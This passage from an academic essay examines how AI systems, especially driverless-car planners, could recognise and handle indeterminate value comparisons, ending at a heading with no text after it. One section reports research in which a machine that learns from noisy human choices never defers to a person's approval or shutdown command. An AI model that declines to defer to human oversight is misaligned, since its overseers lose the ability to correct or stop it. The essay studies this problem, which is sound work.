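In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a 2026 conference paper, Wang agrees that current AI agents cannot identify indeterminate comparisons but finds Goodman's and Chang's arguments unsatisfactory. Chang does not specify which kind of AI she means. Goodman covers only two kinds of machine learning, and wrote before ChatGPT appeared. Neither explains why software should have to recognise hard choices, given that people have long been content with programs that don't. Both also define hard choices in terms of reasons for action, although in Wang's view no program responds to reasons. Wang also complains that they offer no constructive proposal, which is fair to Goodman but seems unfair to Chang.

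Wang gives three reasons why recognition matters. If experts agree that several sets of weights are permissible, a program with only one set misrepresents their view. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had left his mother without hesitating. And software trained on people's choices cannot reliably learn their values, because the data do not show which choices were hard. The second reason is the least convincing, since Wang admits that people already rely on ordinary software that finds nothing hard.

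Scalarisation, which combines all objectives into a single score, presupposes a complete ordering of the options, so it always produces a winner or a tie. Many engineers therefore use a *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes this approach, which accepts that some pairs of options are incomparable, as the standard technical response to conflicting values.

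But a front does not show which pairs are open. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, so both are on the front, yet nobody would find the choice hard. The vehicle case gives the same result for three quite different comparisons:

| Risk to each person on path B | Weights accepted | Both paths on the front? | How the paths compare |
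|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 to 0.9 | Yes | Open |
| 0.08 | 0.75 only | Yes | Equal |
| 0.067 | 0.6 to 0.9 | Yes | B is better |

Another possible signal is *entropy*, which measures how evenly a program spreads probability across its options. It is high for a 50/50 split and low for 90/10. Wang points out that an even split could result from a tie or from uncertainty, such as fog in front of a camera, as well as from indeterminacy. Low entropy doesn't rule out indeterminacy either, because a planner with w fixed at 0.6 could give path B nearly all the probability even though other defensible weights favour A.

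Wang treats language models separately. A chatbot asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday can call the choice hard and explain why. But it does this by predicting text, so the argument about optimisation may not apply to it. Wang therefore regards the chatbot as playing the part of a decision-maker. This description seems less plausible for an agent that goes on to book the flight. Training a model on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, does not avoid the problem, because the training still combines objectives into one reward.

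Wang argues that even if language models do make choices, no study has shown that they can identify open comparisons. Studies of their economic rationality assume a complete ordering, and studies of moral dilemmas test for conflicts between principles, which show only that neither option dominates. Wang thinks choices alone cannot reveal whether a comparison is open. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because researchers could run the small improvement test. If a model's answers split evenly between A and B, and still do after a clear improvement to A, the model was probably not treating them as exactly equal, though the split could still come from uncertainty or noise.

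### A unanimous vote among weights

Wang's suggested remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of models that vote. Most ensembles combine votes to improve accuracy, but Wang would use this one to detect disagreement. Each model would score the options with a different defensible set of weights, and the program would call one option better only if every model agreed. The proposal builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea of permissible orderings, which they compare to the members of a jury.

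Here is the vote with four models, whose weights are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9:

| Comparison | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (risk 0.20) against B | B | B | A | A | 2–2, open |
| A+ (risk 0.19) against B | B | A+ | A+ | A+ | 3–1, open |
| Path A at a risk of 0.17 against B | A | A | A | A | 4–0, A is better |

Path A wins every vote only if its risk is below 0.176. If two paths carry identical risks for the same number of people, all four models return a tie. The ensemble can therefore distinguish a clear winner, a tie and an open comparison, which a Pareto front cannot. It also passes the small improvement test, because the models still disagree after A is improved to A+. A majority vote would have chosen A+, even though B is better under one defensible weight.

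The ensemble cannot show why its models disagree. Wang contrasts it with *robust optimisation*, in which engineers assume that one set of weights is correct and protect against not knowing which. But the votes on A and B would split two to two with or without that assumption. Wang's objection to entropy therefore also applies, in part, to the ensemble. The ensemble can distinguish an open comparison from a tie, but not from ignorance about the correct weights, and only the people who chose the weights know which of those two they had in mind.

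They also strongly affect the result. With a range of 0.6 to 0.74, B would win every vote, and with 0.76 to 0.9, A would. With a range of 0 to 1, every pair in which neither path dominates would be open, and the ensemble would add nothing to a Pareto front. A manufacturer could remove inconvenient open results by narrowing the range. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reinterprets Chang's hard choices as arising between different stakeholders, some of whom seek power over the outcome. That seems right for the vehicle, since pedestrians and manufacturers may want different ranges. A wide range is easier for them all to accept, but it settles fewer cases.

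The range also has sharp boundaries. With a lower limit of 0.6, path A wins at a risk of 0.1759 but not at 0.1761. Lowering the limit to 0.59 would move the threshold to 0.1744. Nobody can estimate risks that precisely, or believes that defensible weights stop at exactly 0.6, so the ensemble replaces one arbitrary number with two. This is still an improvement, because a small change in a single weight can switch the answer from A to B, whereas a small change in a limit only switches it from A to "open". That benefit could disappear if the rule for open cases then selected B.

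Engineers also have to include the extreme weights. At a risk of 0.18, an ensemble using weights of 0.65, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 would select path A in all four cases, although a weight of 0.6 would select B.

Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model. That is likely if each member is a large neural network that must evaluate every trajectory, but for a simple weighted sum the extra time is negligible. The program has to estimate the risks only once, and because the difference between two paths' weighted sums changes linearly with w, it needs to check only the two ends of the range. The serious delay would come from consulting a person about the open cases.

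### What forced choices hide

Engineers could try to learn the weights from people's choices instead of setting them, but the data may not show which comparisons are indeterminate, because a choice is recorded the same way however it was made. Wang notes that a traveller who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and formed a preference after further thought.

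Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this can make machines less willing to accept supervision. (Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration, in this case obeying a shutdown command, outweigh any amount of another.) They analyse a game in which a machine tries to do what is best for a person but must learn what that is from the person's choices. The machine can act, do nothing, or defer, which lets the person approve the action or switch the machine off.

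Deferring to the person is always optimal if they choose perfectly and the machine is uncertain what they want, but never optimal if they make mistakes and the machine has no uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which machines learned from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

They next consider a person who has two competing utility functions and must choose between incomparable options. She might combine the functions with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Her choices will then sometimes reverse, and the machine will treat the reversals as mistakes, even though she never picks an option that is worse according to both functions.

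Suppose one of the vehicle experts has to choose, and each time she is equally likely to use any weight from 0.6 to 0.9. She will choose A over B half the time and A+ over B about 71% of the time, but A+ over A every time. A system that assumes a complete ordering would represent her as slightly preferring A+ to B, and would wrongly count the 29% of her answers that favour B over A+ as mistakes. Developers of language models often collect training data this way, showing people two answers and requiring them to pick one.

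Benavoli and colleagues would let people select both options. In one example, a simulated person had two hidden utility functions and kept any option that was best according to at least one of them. Software used 100 such choices to recover both functions, apart from differences of scale that don't affect any choice. With two options, this works like Wang's unanimous vote, except that the software learns the models from data. If the two functions were the scores at weights of 0.6 and 0.9, the rule would keep both A and B.

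Wang doubts that this kind of data collection would work on a large scale, because few people can reliably distinguish incomparable options from equal ones or from their own uncertainty. Experts trained in philosophy might manage it, but they would not represent the public. This is a serious problem for the proposal, since someone who selects both answers might just be tired. A follow-up question with one option slightly improved would at least detect some of the ties.

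The word "requires" in the paper's title also seems too strong. By the paper's results, a machine that represents its uncertainty may still defer to someone who appears to make mistakes. Allowing incomparable options restores the guarantee that deferring to a rational person is never dominated, but other actions may be undominated too. The argument gives a good reason to stop forcing choices on people, but it does not show that safety always requires incomplete preferences.

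### Resolving a hard choice or only picking

A program that correctly classifies the comparison between A and B as open still has to do something. Wang distinguishes *picking* an option, for instance by tossing a coin, from *resolving* the choice, which means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. If Sartre's student decided to join the Free French after deliberating, he would have changed his priorities and in that sense remade himself, whereas a coin toss would have left his priorities unchanged.

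Wang knows of no technology that lets AI agents change their objectives in this way. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only under rules that people wrote for human purposes. Wang is also unsure whether anyone should build a machine that could do more. Its objectives might drift from human ones and become harder to explain, and people may want to reserve some value trade-offs for themselves. On the other hand, Wang thinks people could hold a machine accountable for a hard choice only if the machine had resolved it, though he calls the possibility of holding machines accountable a big "if".

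The case for letting a vehicle's software resolve indeterminate comparisons itself looks weak. The lone pedestrian gains nothing from the software having deliberated about its priorities, and two identical cars could reach different conclusions about the same emergency.

Some open comparisons can be settled without anyone choosing a weight. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent that divides a broad option into more specific ones and considers how each serves its values. This can reveal an option that dominates the alternatives. If "path A" covered both coasting and braking hard, and braking hard reduced the pedestrian's risk to 0.07, braking hard on path A would have a lower total risk and a lower highest individual risk than B. Software can search for such options without changing its objectives, but there may be none.

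If the choice remains open, Chang would have people commit to an answer. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that only people with the right authority can make such a commitment, much as only a chairperson can run a meeting. Robots have no such authority, and it is unclear whether their designers do. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine can change the result of an election without having the right to decide it. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user, but a vehicle in an emergency has no time to do this, and its passenger has no obvious authority to choose which pedestrian to put at risk.

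Laitinen and Sahlgren also warn that a commitment may create new hard cases, because a robot whose designers have ranked one option above another may later meet an improved version of the lower-ranked one. In the vehicle example, such cases existed before the commitment. Suppose the company commits itself to A by raising the lower limit to just above 0.75, and the vehicle then meets a version of path B with a risk of 0.075 for each person. That comparison was already open under the original range and remains open.

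They end with a simpler possibility that they think deserves a closer look. The robot could treat every option in a hard choice as good enough and toss a coin, which Chang rules out for options that are on a par.

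## Ways to get one answer from an indeterminate rule

When a ranking has gaps, the economist Amartya Sen recommends something close to treating every remaining option as good enough. He says people should choose a *maximal option*, one that is not determinately worse than any available alternative, rather than look for a best option, which may not exist. Suppose the vehicle can take A, B or A+ (path A at a risk of 0.19). A is determinately worse than A+, but neither A+ nor B is determinately worse than the other, so the vehicle may take either A+ or B.

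Sen's rule is quick, and it doesn't treat the experts' values as settling more than they do. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Anders Herlitz tightens it by also excluding any option that is beaten at every weight, even if different alternatives beat it at different weights. For example, a path C that puts two people at a risk of 0.113 each beats A+ at weights below about 0.68 and beats B at weights above about 0.70. Neither A+ nor B beats C at every weight, but at each weight at least one of them does. A program that only compared paths two at a time would wrongly keep C.

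Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, accepts that people may choose a maximal option but thinks the choice is only partly justified. If the vehicle takes path B, its manufacturer can explain to the three pedestrians why B was not ruled out. It can't explain why the vehicle took B rather than A+, because the reasons for B don't outweigh the reasons for A+. Boot thinks this hardly matters to someone choosing a cheese but matters a great deal to a judge choosing between two valid claims. Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, agrees. He thinks decisions affecting many people need legitimacy, and that showing an option to be maximal gives less legitimacy than showing it to be best.

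### Losses across many vehicles

Picking freely among maximal options can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a car in Hamburg can take A+ or B, and a car in Munich can take A or B. The Hamburg car takes B and the Munich car takes A, and each choice is permissible.

| | Hamburg | Munich | Total expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the cars did | B | A | 0.44 | 0.20 |
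| The reverse | A+ | B | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The reverse choices would have avoided 0.01 expected deaths and also lowered the highest individual risk, so they are better at every weight. Over a thousand such pairs of emergencies, about ten more people would die than necessary, out of roughly 440, with no benefit to anyone.

The loss arises because the two choices are independent. No single weight could produce both, since choosing B over A+ requires a weight below 0.6875 and choosing A over B requires one above 0.75. A single decision-maker can avoid a money pump by remembering the options it has turned down, but separate cars would have to share their records or follow the same rule from the start.

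An investigator who looked at either crash alone would find no fault. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a paper on teaching human values to automated systems, argues that people may care about features of a whole decision rule that can't be broken down into single cases. Its example is wanting the rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. Other such features are avoidable losses across a fleet and a pattern of usually deciding open cases against people walking alone.

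### Adding a secondary criterion

As Benavoli and colleagues note, people often choose between incomparable options in two stages. They first identify the maximal options, which are those the main rule leaves open, and then choose among them using a further rule, called a *secondary criterion*. In *Nondeterminacy, two-step models and justified choice*, Herlitz (2019) examines whether such procedures are consistent.

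Suppose the vehicle takes whichever maximal path needs the least steering, because that path is the easiest for other road users to predict. Path A is straight ahead, path B needs a slight swerve, and A+ needs a sharp one. This secondary criterion ranks A first, B second and A+ last.

1. With all three paths available, the vehicle discards A, because A+ is better. B needs less steering than A+, so the vehicle takes B.
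2. Now suppose a parked van blocks A+. Paths A and B are both maximal, and A needs less steering, so the vehicle takes A.

This breaks *contraction consistency*, the requirement that an option permissible in one set of options is also permissible in any smaller set that contains it. B was permissible when there were three paths but is impermissible when there are two, although neither A nor B has changed.

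Herlitz allows that someone could accept such reversals, and some philosophers think the right choice between two options can depend on what else is available. Accepting them seems hard to defend here, because many planners sample trajectories, and whether A+ is on the list might depend on how densely the planner sampled. The three people on path B would be in danger because the software had found, but not chosen, a slightly safer path that endangers someone else.

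Applying the criterion to every pair, without first discarding A, would be worse because the ranking would be circular. A+ beats A on the main rule, A beats B on steering, and B beats A+ on steering, so every path is worse than some other path.

Herlitz's remedy is to restrict which secondary criteria can be used. On the vagueness account, a secondary criterion must be an acceptable way of making the main rule precise. People can draw the line for "bald" in many places, but they can't call one man bald and say that another man with the same pattern of hair, but less of it, is not. Similarly, a criterion for the vehicle must settle how total deaths trade off against individual risk, which the experts left open. Steering fails because no weight ranks A above A+. Herlitz also requires people to use the same criterion every time, which would prevent the loss in Hamburg and Munich.

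A criterion that avoids these problems may still amount to fixing the weight. Suppose the vehicle takes the maximal path with the fewest expected deaths. Apart from exact ties, this is always the path with the lowest cost when w is 0.9, the top of the range, because the difference between two paths' costs changes steadily with w. Similarly, taking the maximal path with the lowest individual risk is the same as setting w to 0.6. Engineers who adopted either criterion might wrongly believe they had left the weight open.

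Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, raise a different objection. They argue that a factor important enough to settle ties between patients should also count the rest of the time, as one of the main considerations but with a low weight. They point out that a supposedly minor factor can have a large effect when a rule sorts patients into broad groups, as Australian pandemic guidelines did with their "high priority" group. Their argument is about ties, but open comparisons should be more common than exact ties, so a minor factor would decide more cases. In the vehicle, a few degrees of steering would determine who is in danger, although the experts didn't think that even cutting a pedestrian's risk of death by 0.01 was enough to settle the matter.

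### Braking in the lane

A default such as braking hard and staying in the lane is the extreme form of the steering criterion. It is much safer if used only in open cases, because the weight range has already excluded extreme choices such as driving into a crowd to spare one person. If path B is unchanged, the lone pedestrian's risk in an open case is at least 0.176, so taking B because it is straight ahead causes at most about six more deaths per hundred such emergencies than taking A.

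The default is also easy to explain and gives pedestrians some idea of what a car will do. But it produces the loss across the fleet under some street layouts. If B is straight ahead in Hamburg and A is straight ahead in Munich, the cars make the pair of choices that is worse at every weight.

Engineers could at least remove the odd effect of A+ by having the vehicle stay on the path straight ahead unless another path is better at every weight in the range. If A is straight ahead, the vehicle would move to A+ when it was available and otherwise stay on A, so the three people on path B would be safe either way. This rule still gives no answer when two paths are both better than the one straight ahead and neither is better than the other.

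### Drawing lots

A lottery chooses at random, so the result doesn't depend on who is standing straight ahead. Jølstad and Gustavsson favour lotteries for ties. They cite John Broome's argument that a draw makes the result less unfair by giving each person a "surrogate satisfaction", a chance at the good that not everyone can have. They doubt that a factor that matters only in ties could outweigh the reasons for a lottery. A random draw also protects well against prejudice, since nobody can steer it towards a favoured group.

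Boot rejects coin tosses for important claims of justice, arguing that they settle the matter by randomness instead of reason. A fair coin also ignores how strong the case for each path is. If the lone pedestrian's risk were 0.18, path A would be better at every weight above 0.625, which is more than nine-tenths of the range. If the risk were 0.22, A would be better only above 0.875. The coin would give A a 50% chance at either risk.

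Separate coin tosses don't prevent the loss across the fleet either. If the Hamburg and Munich cars each toss a fair coin, they make the worse pair of choices a quarter of the time. On average, 0.435 people die, compared with 0.43 if the Hamburg car takes A+ and the Munich car takes B.

It helps to draw a weight instead of a path. If each car drew its own weight evenly from the range, the worse pair would come up about 15% of the time. If the engineers drew a single weight for the whole fleet, the worse pair would never come up, and every car would respond to the same emergency in the same way. But the draw would then happen only once, perhaps years before the crash, and someone who often walks alone would be subject to the result for as long as the software was in use.

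### Averaging over the weight range

Averaging takes account of the whole range, so it may seem less arbitrary than a draw. It makes good sense for anyone who thinks there is a correct but unknown weight, because the average can then serve as a best estimate. If no weight is correct, there is nothing to estimate and no obvious reason to count every part of the range equally.

In the vehicle case, the midpoint of the range is 0.75, where A and B each have a cost of exactly 0.20. Averaging therefore turns an open comparison into a tie, and a very small change to the range breaks it:

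| Weight range | Midpoint | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | Tie |
| 0.61 to 0.90 | 0.755 | 0.2000 | 0.2008 | A |
| 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.745 | 0.2000 | 0.1992 | B |

Experts who offered 0.6 as a rough lower limit surely didn't mean the second decimal place to settle who should be in danger.

The result also depends on how the experts express their range. If they state it as a ratio, from 1.5 to 9, the midpoint is 5.25. This corresponds to a weight of 0.84, which makes path A clearly better.

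### Handing over to a person

Passing hard choices to people, as Chang proposes, can work in a hospital but not in a car about to crash. At 50 km/h, a car 14 metres from a collision has about one second left. In that second, a passenger would have to look up, understand the scene and weigh the risks on two paths, so whatever they did would be little more than a reflex. If the car waited for an instruction, it could also lose time in which it might have reduced the risk on both paths.

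More time wouldn't give the passenger an answer either. The experts have thought about the weights at length and still find the comparison open.

When there is time for people to decide the cases a rule leaves open, prejudice can also influence their decisions. In his article on cost-effectiveness, Herlitz argues that imposing a complete ranking moves this risk into the numbers used to rank rather than removing it. If no complete scale is correct, any complete scale must overvalue some health conditions and undervalue others, even if nobody knows which.

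He suggests a remedy for each approach, though he expects neither to remove the risk completely. The designers of a complete scale can adjust it to balance its effects on different groups. For example, if back pain is more common in men, and men already benefit disproportionately from the health system, the designers could change the severity they assign to back pain. If a rule leaves cases open, guidelines can require decision-makers to even out benefits between social groups or forbid them to choose on certain grounds.

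Software can be biased in open cases without anyone being prejudiced. If a program takes the first maximal path on its list, and the list runs from left to right, it will always endanger the people on the left.

### Settling the weight before deployment

The people who write the rule have time to deliberate, which a vehicle lacks. *Ethics2vec* (2025), a paper on inferring automated systems' values from their behaviour, notes that existing methods for handling incommensurable criteria apply when people are designing the system. A public body could spend a year discussing how A compares with B, then give the vehicle only a number to apply.

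In his work on a hybrid theory, Herlitz argues that society as a whole should choose among the maximal options when the rule leaves more than one. *Given reasons*, such as the reasons to improve health and to treat the neediest, apply whether or not anyone has voted for them, and they rule out some options. People make *created reasons* by committing themselves to something, as Chang thinks individuals can when options are on a par. Herlitz says it would be dictatorial for one person to do this on behalf of a whole society. Citizens have to make the commitment knowingly, through fair democratic institutions, and he doesn't think voting in a general election is specific enough. A society might commit itself to solidarity with the weak, for example, and use that ideal to choose among the maximal options. Herlitz (2018), in *Committing to Priorities*, had earlier proposed that collective commitments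 should cap the values used to compare options.

Citizens might settle on a weight of 0.7 for the vehicle. Every car would then rank A+ first, B second and A third, which satisfies contraction consistency and avoids the loss across the fleet. Citizens could not choose 0.2, because the given reasons have already excluded it.

Other writers on health care also defend democratic procedures. *Environmental sustainability and the limits of healthcare resource allocation* argues that people who can't agree on the correct answer can still accept a decision from a fair process in which everyone could put forward their views. *Who decides who goes first?* argues that political representatives should make the final choice about who gets treatment, because people affected by a collective decision should have a part in it. Pedestrians have a similar claim to a say in the weight, since they bear the risk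 even if they never buy or ride in a driverless car.

Critics have attacked both steps of Herlitz's proposal. Wasserman (2024) draws on disputes during the pandemic to argue that deciding which options are on a par is as difficult as deciding between them. The vehicle case supports this, because a narrower range can settle the choice. People who favour B therefore have a reason to argue for a range that stops at 0.74, and the original dispute becomes one about the range. The objection is weaker when the options differ greatly. Almost everyone could agree to exclude a path that endangered 30 people at a risk of 0.08 each, even if they disagreed about whether the range should stop at 0.74.

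Eyal (2024), in *Incommensurability and democratic deliberation in bioethics*, rejects the two main reasons for turning to deliberation: that it produces a definite answer and that it treats the losers with respect. Producing a definite answer is certainly a weak reason by itself, since a coin toss or a regulator could also provide one. Respect for the losers seems a stronger reason, particularly if they had a real chance to change the result.

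Boot worries that majorities change, which makes the rules unstable, and that they can override minorities with legitimate claims. People who often walk alone could be such a minority. Boot also cites a study in which the weight people gave to helping the worst-off patients, relative to the benefit from treatment, varied by a factor of 70. A vote would turn these opinions into a single number without showing that the number was right.

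### How the methods do on the four tests

The table applies the four tests of reliability to the choice between A and B. It takes the weight range as given, although every method relies on it to identify the open cases.

| Method | Same answer each time? | Defensible rule? | Free of an arbitrary weight? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any maximal option | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Secondary criterion unrelated to the main rule | Only if the list of paths is the same | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
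| Staying in the lane | Yes, if the layout is the same | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Lottery for each case | No | Yes, if fairness is the aim | Yes | Yes |
| Average over the range | Yes | Only if a correct weight exists | No | Yes |
| Handover | No | No | Yes | Not in a vehicle |
| Weight fixed by a fair procedure | Yes, until someone revises it | Yes | No | Yes |

No method passes all four tests. A lottery fails only on consistency, and a publicly chosen weight fails only because of the number itself. Staying in the lane comes close to passing, but "you were straight ahead" is a weak reason to give someone who has been hit. For a large fleet, the publicly chosen weight seems better than a lottery, because it prevents deaths that separate lotteries would allow.

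Even a fair procedure leaves such a weight arbitrary in one sense. If a public body adopts 0.76, there is no reason why 0.74 would have been wrong, yet it would have reversed the decision between A and B. But people also call a decision arbitrary when someone imposes it without having to answer to those affected, and a fair procedure can correct that. The lone pedestrian would at least have had a say before anyone knew who would be in front of the car.

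Speed limits are arbitrary in a similar way. Nobody can show that 50 km/h is right and 51 is wrong, yet a driver caught at 70 has no serious complaint about the number. The comparison makes the weight look slightly more acceptable than it is, because a speed limit restricts all drivers equally, while a weight above 0.75 puts the risk in this case on the person who is alone. Publishing the whole range along with the chosen weight would let people see which decisions depended on the choice. The procedure would also have to cover the choice of formula, because using average risk instead of total deaths can reverse the decision at the same weight.

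Two countries could follow equally fair procedures and adopt weights of 0.7 and 0.8. The same car in the same emergency would then take path B in one country and path A in the other, and neither country would have made a mistake.

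## How stable the judgments behind the weights are

Few people could say directly whether w should be 0.7 or 0.8. Researchers who want to base weights on public opinion therefore show people pairs of cases, ask which is better, and work out the weights from the answers. This only works if the answers reflect a view that stays the same long enough to measure.

### How choices become weights

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, and the bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to choose the option with the higher one. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, apply it to a choice between two patients who need the same kidney:

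log [P(A) / P(B)] = Σⱼ βⱼ (Aⱼ − Bⱼ)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses patient A, Aⱼ is patient A's value on feature j (such as years of life gained), and βⱼ is the weight on that feature. Software finds the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

The same formula works for the vehicle's two paths. Path A has 0.04 fewer expected deaths than path B, but its highest individual risk is 0.12 greater. If β_D is the weight against expected deaths and β_R the weight against individual risk, then:

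log [P(A) / P(B)] = 0.04β_D − 0.12β_R

Suppose the best fit for one person is β_D = 40 and β_R = 10. Deaths count four times as much as individual risk, so w is 0.8. The right-hand side is 0.4, so the person chooses path A about 60% of the time. For someone with weights of 400 and 100, w is still 0.8, but the right-hand side is 4 and the person chooses A 98% of the time. The ratio of the weights shows a person's priorities, and their overall size shows how consistently the person applies them.

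If a person chooses each path half the time, the model gives both paths the same score, so it would record an indeterminate comparison as a tie.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey of this kind, the Moral Machine (Awad and colleagues, 2018), asked people what a driverless car should do when it had to harm either its passengers or pedestrians. The survey varied the characteristics of the passengers and pedestrians to find out which ones affected the choices (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers to build a voting system. They trained models to predict individual voters' judgments and combined the predictions, so that a car could estimate how the voters would decide a new dilemma.

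One objection to using popular preferences is that acting on them may be forbidden. The German ethics commission's rule 9 forbids distinctions by age or gender, however many people favour them. The dilemmas also specified who would be harmed, while a real planner compares risks of harm, such as 0.20 and 0.08.

Feffer and colleagues pointed out in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) that combining people's answers can also override minority views. Suppose 60% of voters think w should be 0.8 and 40% think it should be 0.6. In a majority vote, path A wins, and the minority loses every time this emergency occurs. If the designers average the weights instead, they get 0.72 and path B wins. The result can therefore depend on how the designers combine the answers, even if every voter's view is clear.

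### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues point out that researchers who build such models almost always ask each person only once. They tested what happens when the same people see the same cases again.

Their participants chose between pairs of fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each session. Six pairs came up in every session, three meant to be easy and three meant to divide opinion. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeated pair. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the responses of the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

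In one contested pair from the larger study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependant, has waited five years for a kidney, could work 20 hours a week and is underweight. The second would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependants, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

The researchers measured response stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice. In the larger study, stability was at least 99% for the clear pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the contested ones. The abstract gives the instability in contested cases as around 10 to 18%, although the averages for individual pairs range from about 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time for each of the six pairs.

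These percentages make people look steadier than they are. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, their answers on any two occasions will differ about 24% of the time. The lowest possible score is 50%, and a person who tossed a coin for every answer would average about 59% over 20 showings.

People's answers tended to be less stable when their own Bradley-Terry scores for the two patients were close. Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the changes. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they changed it there less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair described above. The number of features to compare doesn't explain the changes either, because one of the clear pairs differed on all five features and was still 99% stable.

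Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study with a similar design. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, and described each patient by eight features. Six pairs came up twice in every session:

- In two pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other.
- In two pairs, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal.
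- In two pairs, four features favoured each patient.

Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs. It was significantly lower for pairs with a single feature on one side, and higher among people who took more features into account.

The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained neural networks on some of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. For the 153 people whose individual answers and overall pattern of choices were both less stable than the median, one network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were more stable on both. GPT-2, an older language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, did 5 points worse on the less stable group.

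Both studies asked members of the public about hypothetical patients. Doctors, or people who had to live with the result, might be more consistent. The participants in the larger study had passed attention checks and come back at least twice, so they were probably more careful than the average survey respondent.

### Noise, learning or an open comparison

People might change their answers because they make random errors, because they are changing their minds, or because neither patient is determinately the better choice. Each explanation has a different consequence for the weights.

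If the changes are noise, designers can collect more answers and average them. Suppose everyone has a true preference about the contested pair but gives the opposite answer 13.6% of the time. A true majority of 54% would show up as about 52.9%. Random errors equally likely in both directions make a majority look smaller but do not reverse it, at least in a large sample. Noise is therefore a bigger problem for software that imitates one doctor than for software that follows a national survey.

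Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it is associated with how hard people found a case and how long they thought about it. This does not seem to follow, because under the Bradley-Terry model purely random errors are also most common when two scores are close. The association with difficulty therefore fits noise as well as it fits genuine doubt.

If people are learning as they answer, their later answers should count for more. There is some evidence that they are. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four of 20 participants changed an opinion during the conversation. In the larger survey, the people with the most stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired. Their choices would look the same in both cases,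 but only the first explanation is a good reason to prefer the later answers.

However, learning probably does not account for most of the changes. If people were steadily moving towards a new view, models fitted to two of their sessions should agree much less when the sessions were further apart. Agreement did fall as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12.

If the comparison is indeterminate, averaging the experts' answers is a mistake because it can turn the comparison into a tie, as the midpoint of their range does for A and B. Designers should record the range instead. Collecting more answers would only show the ends of that range more precisely.

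### What people mean by tossing a coin

Most surveys force people to choose, so they can't show which of these explanations is right. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 kidney questions and allowed one group to answer that a coin toss should decide.

| Group | Votes for the majority's patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
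| Coin toss allowed (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | Not offered |

Coin tosses made up 30% of the answers. When people had to choose a patient, the majority's patient got 83% of the votes. Discarding the coin tosses gives that patient 89%, and splitting them equally between the two patients gives 77%. Researchers often assume that they can use either method, but neither reproduces the forced-vote result here.

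If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the people who wanted a coin toss would have chosen the majority's patient when forced. Many of them must have favored one patient but thought the difference was no basis for deciding who gets a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues describe a case consistent with this, in which two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to toss a coin when they could. This comparison is determinate, since one patient is slightly better on the only feature that differs. People seem to have thought it unfair to choose between the patients on the basis of one drink a week.

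A second study, by McElfresh and colleagues, compared explanations of indecision by fitting several models to the answers of each of the 106 people who had tossed a coin at least once in 40 questions. The model that best fit 29 of them was one in which people toss a coin when the patients seem nearly equal. For another 22, the best fit was a model in which they do so when both patients seem deserving. The conflict model, in which people toss a coin unless one patient is better on every feature, was not the best fit for anyone.

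The conflict model was extreme, so that result is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that indeterminacy causes indecision. The model is equivalent to accepting every possible weight from 0 to 1, which hardly anyone does. A model with a narrower range of weights for each person would have been a fairer test.

### Language models choosing kidney recipients

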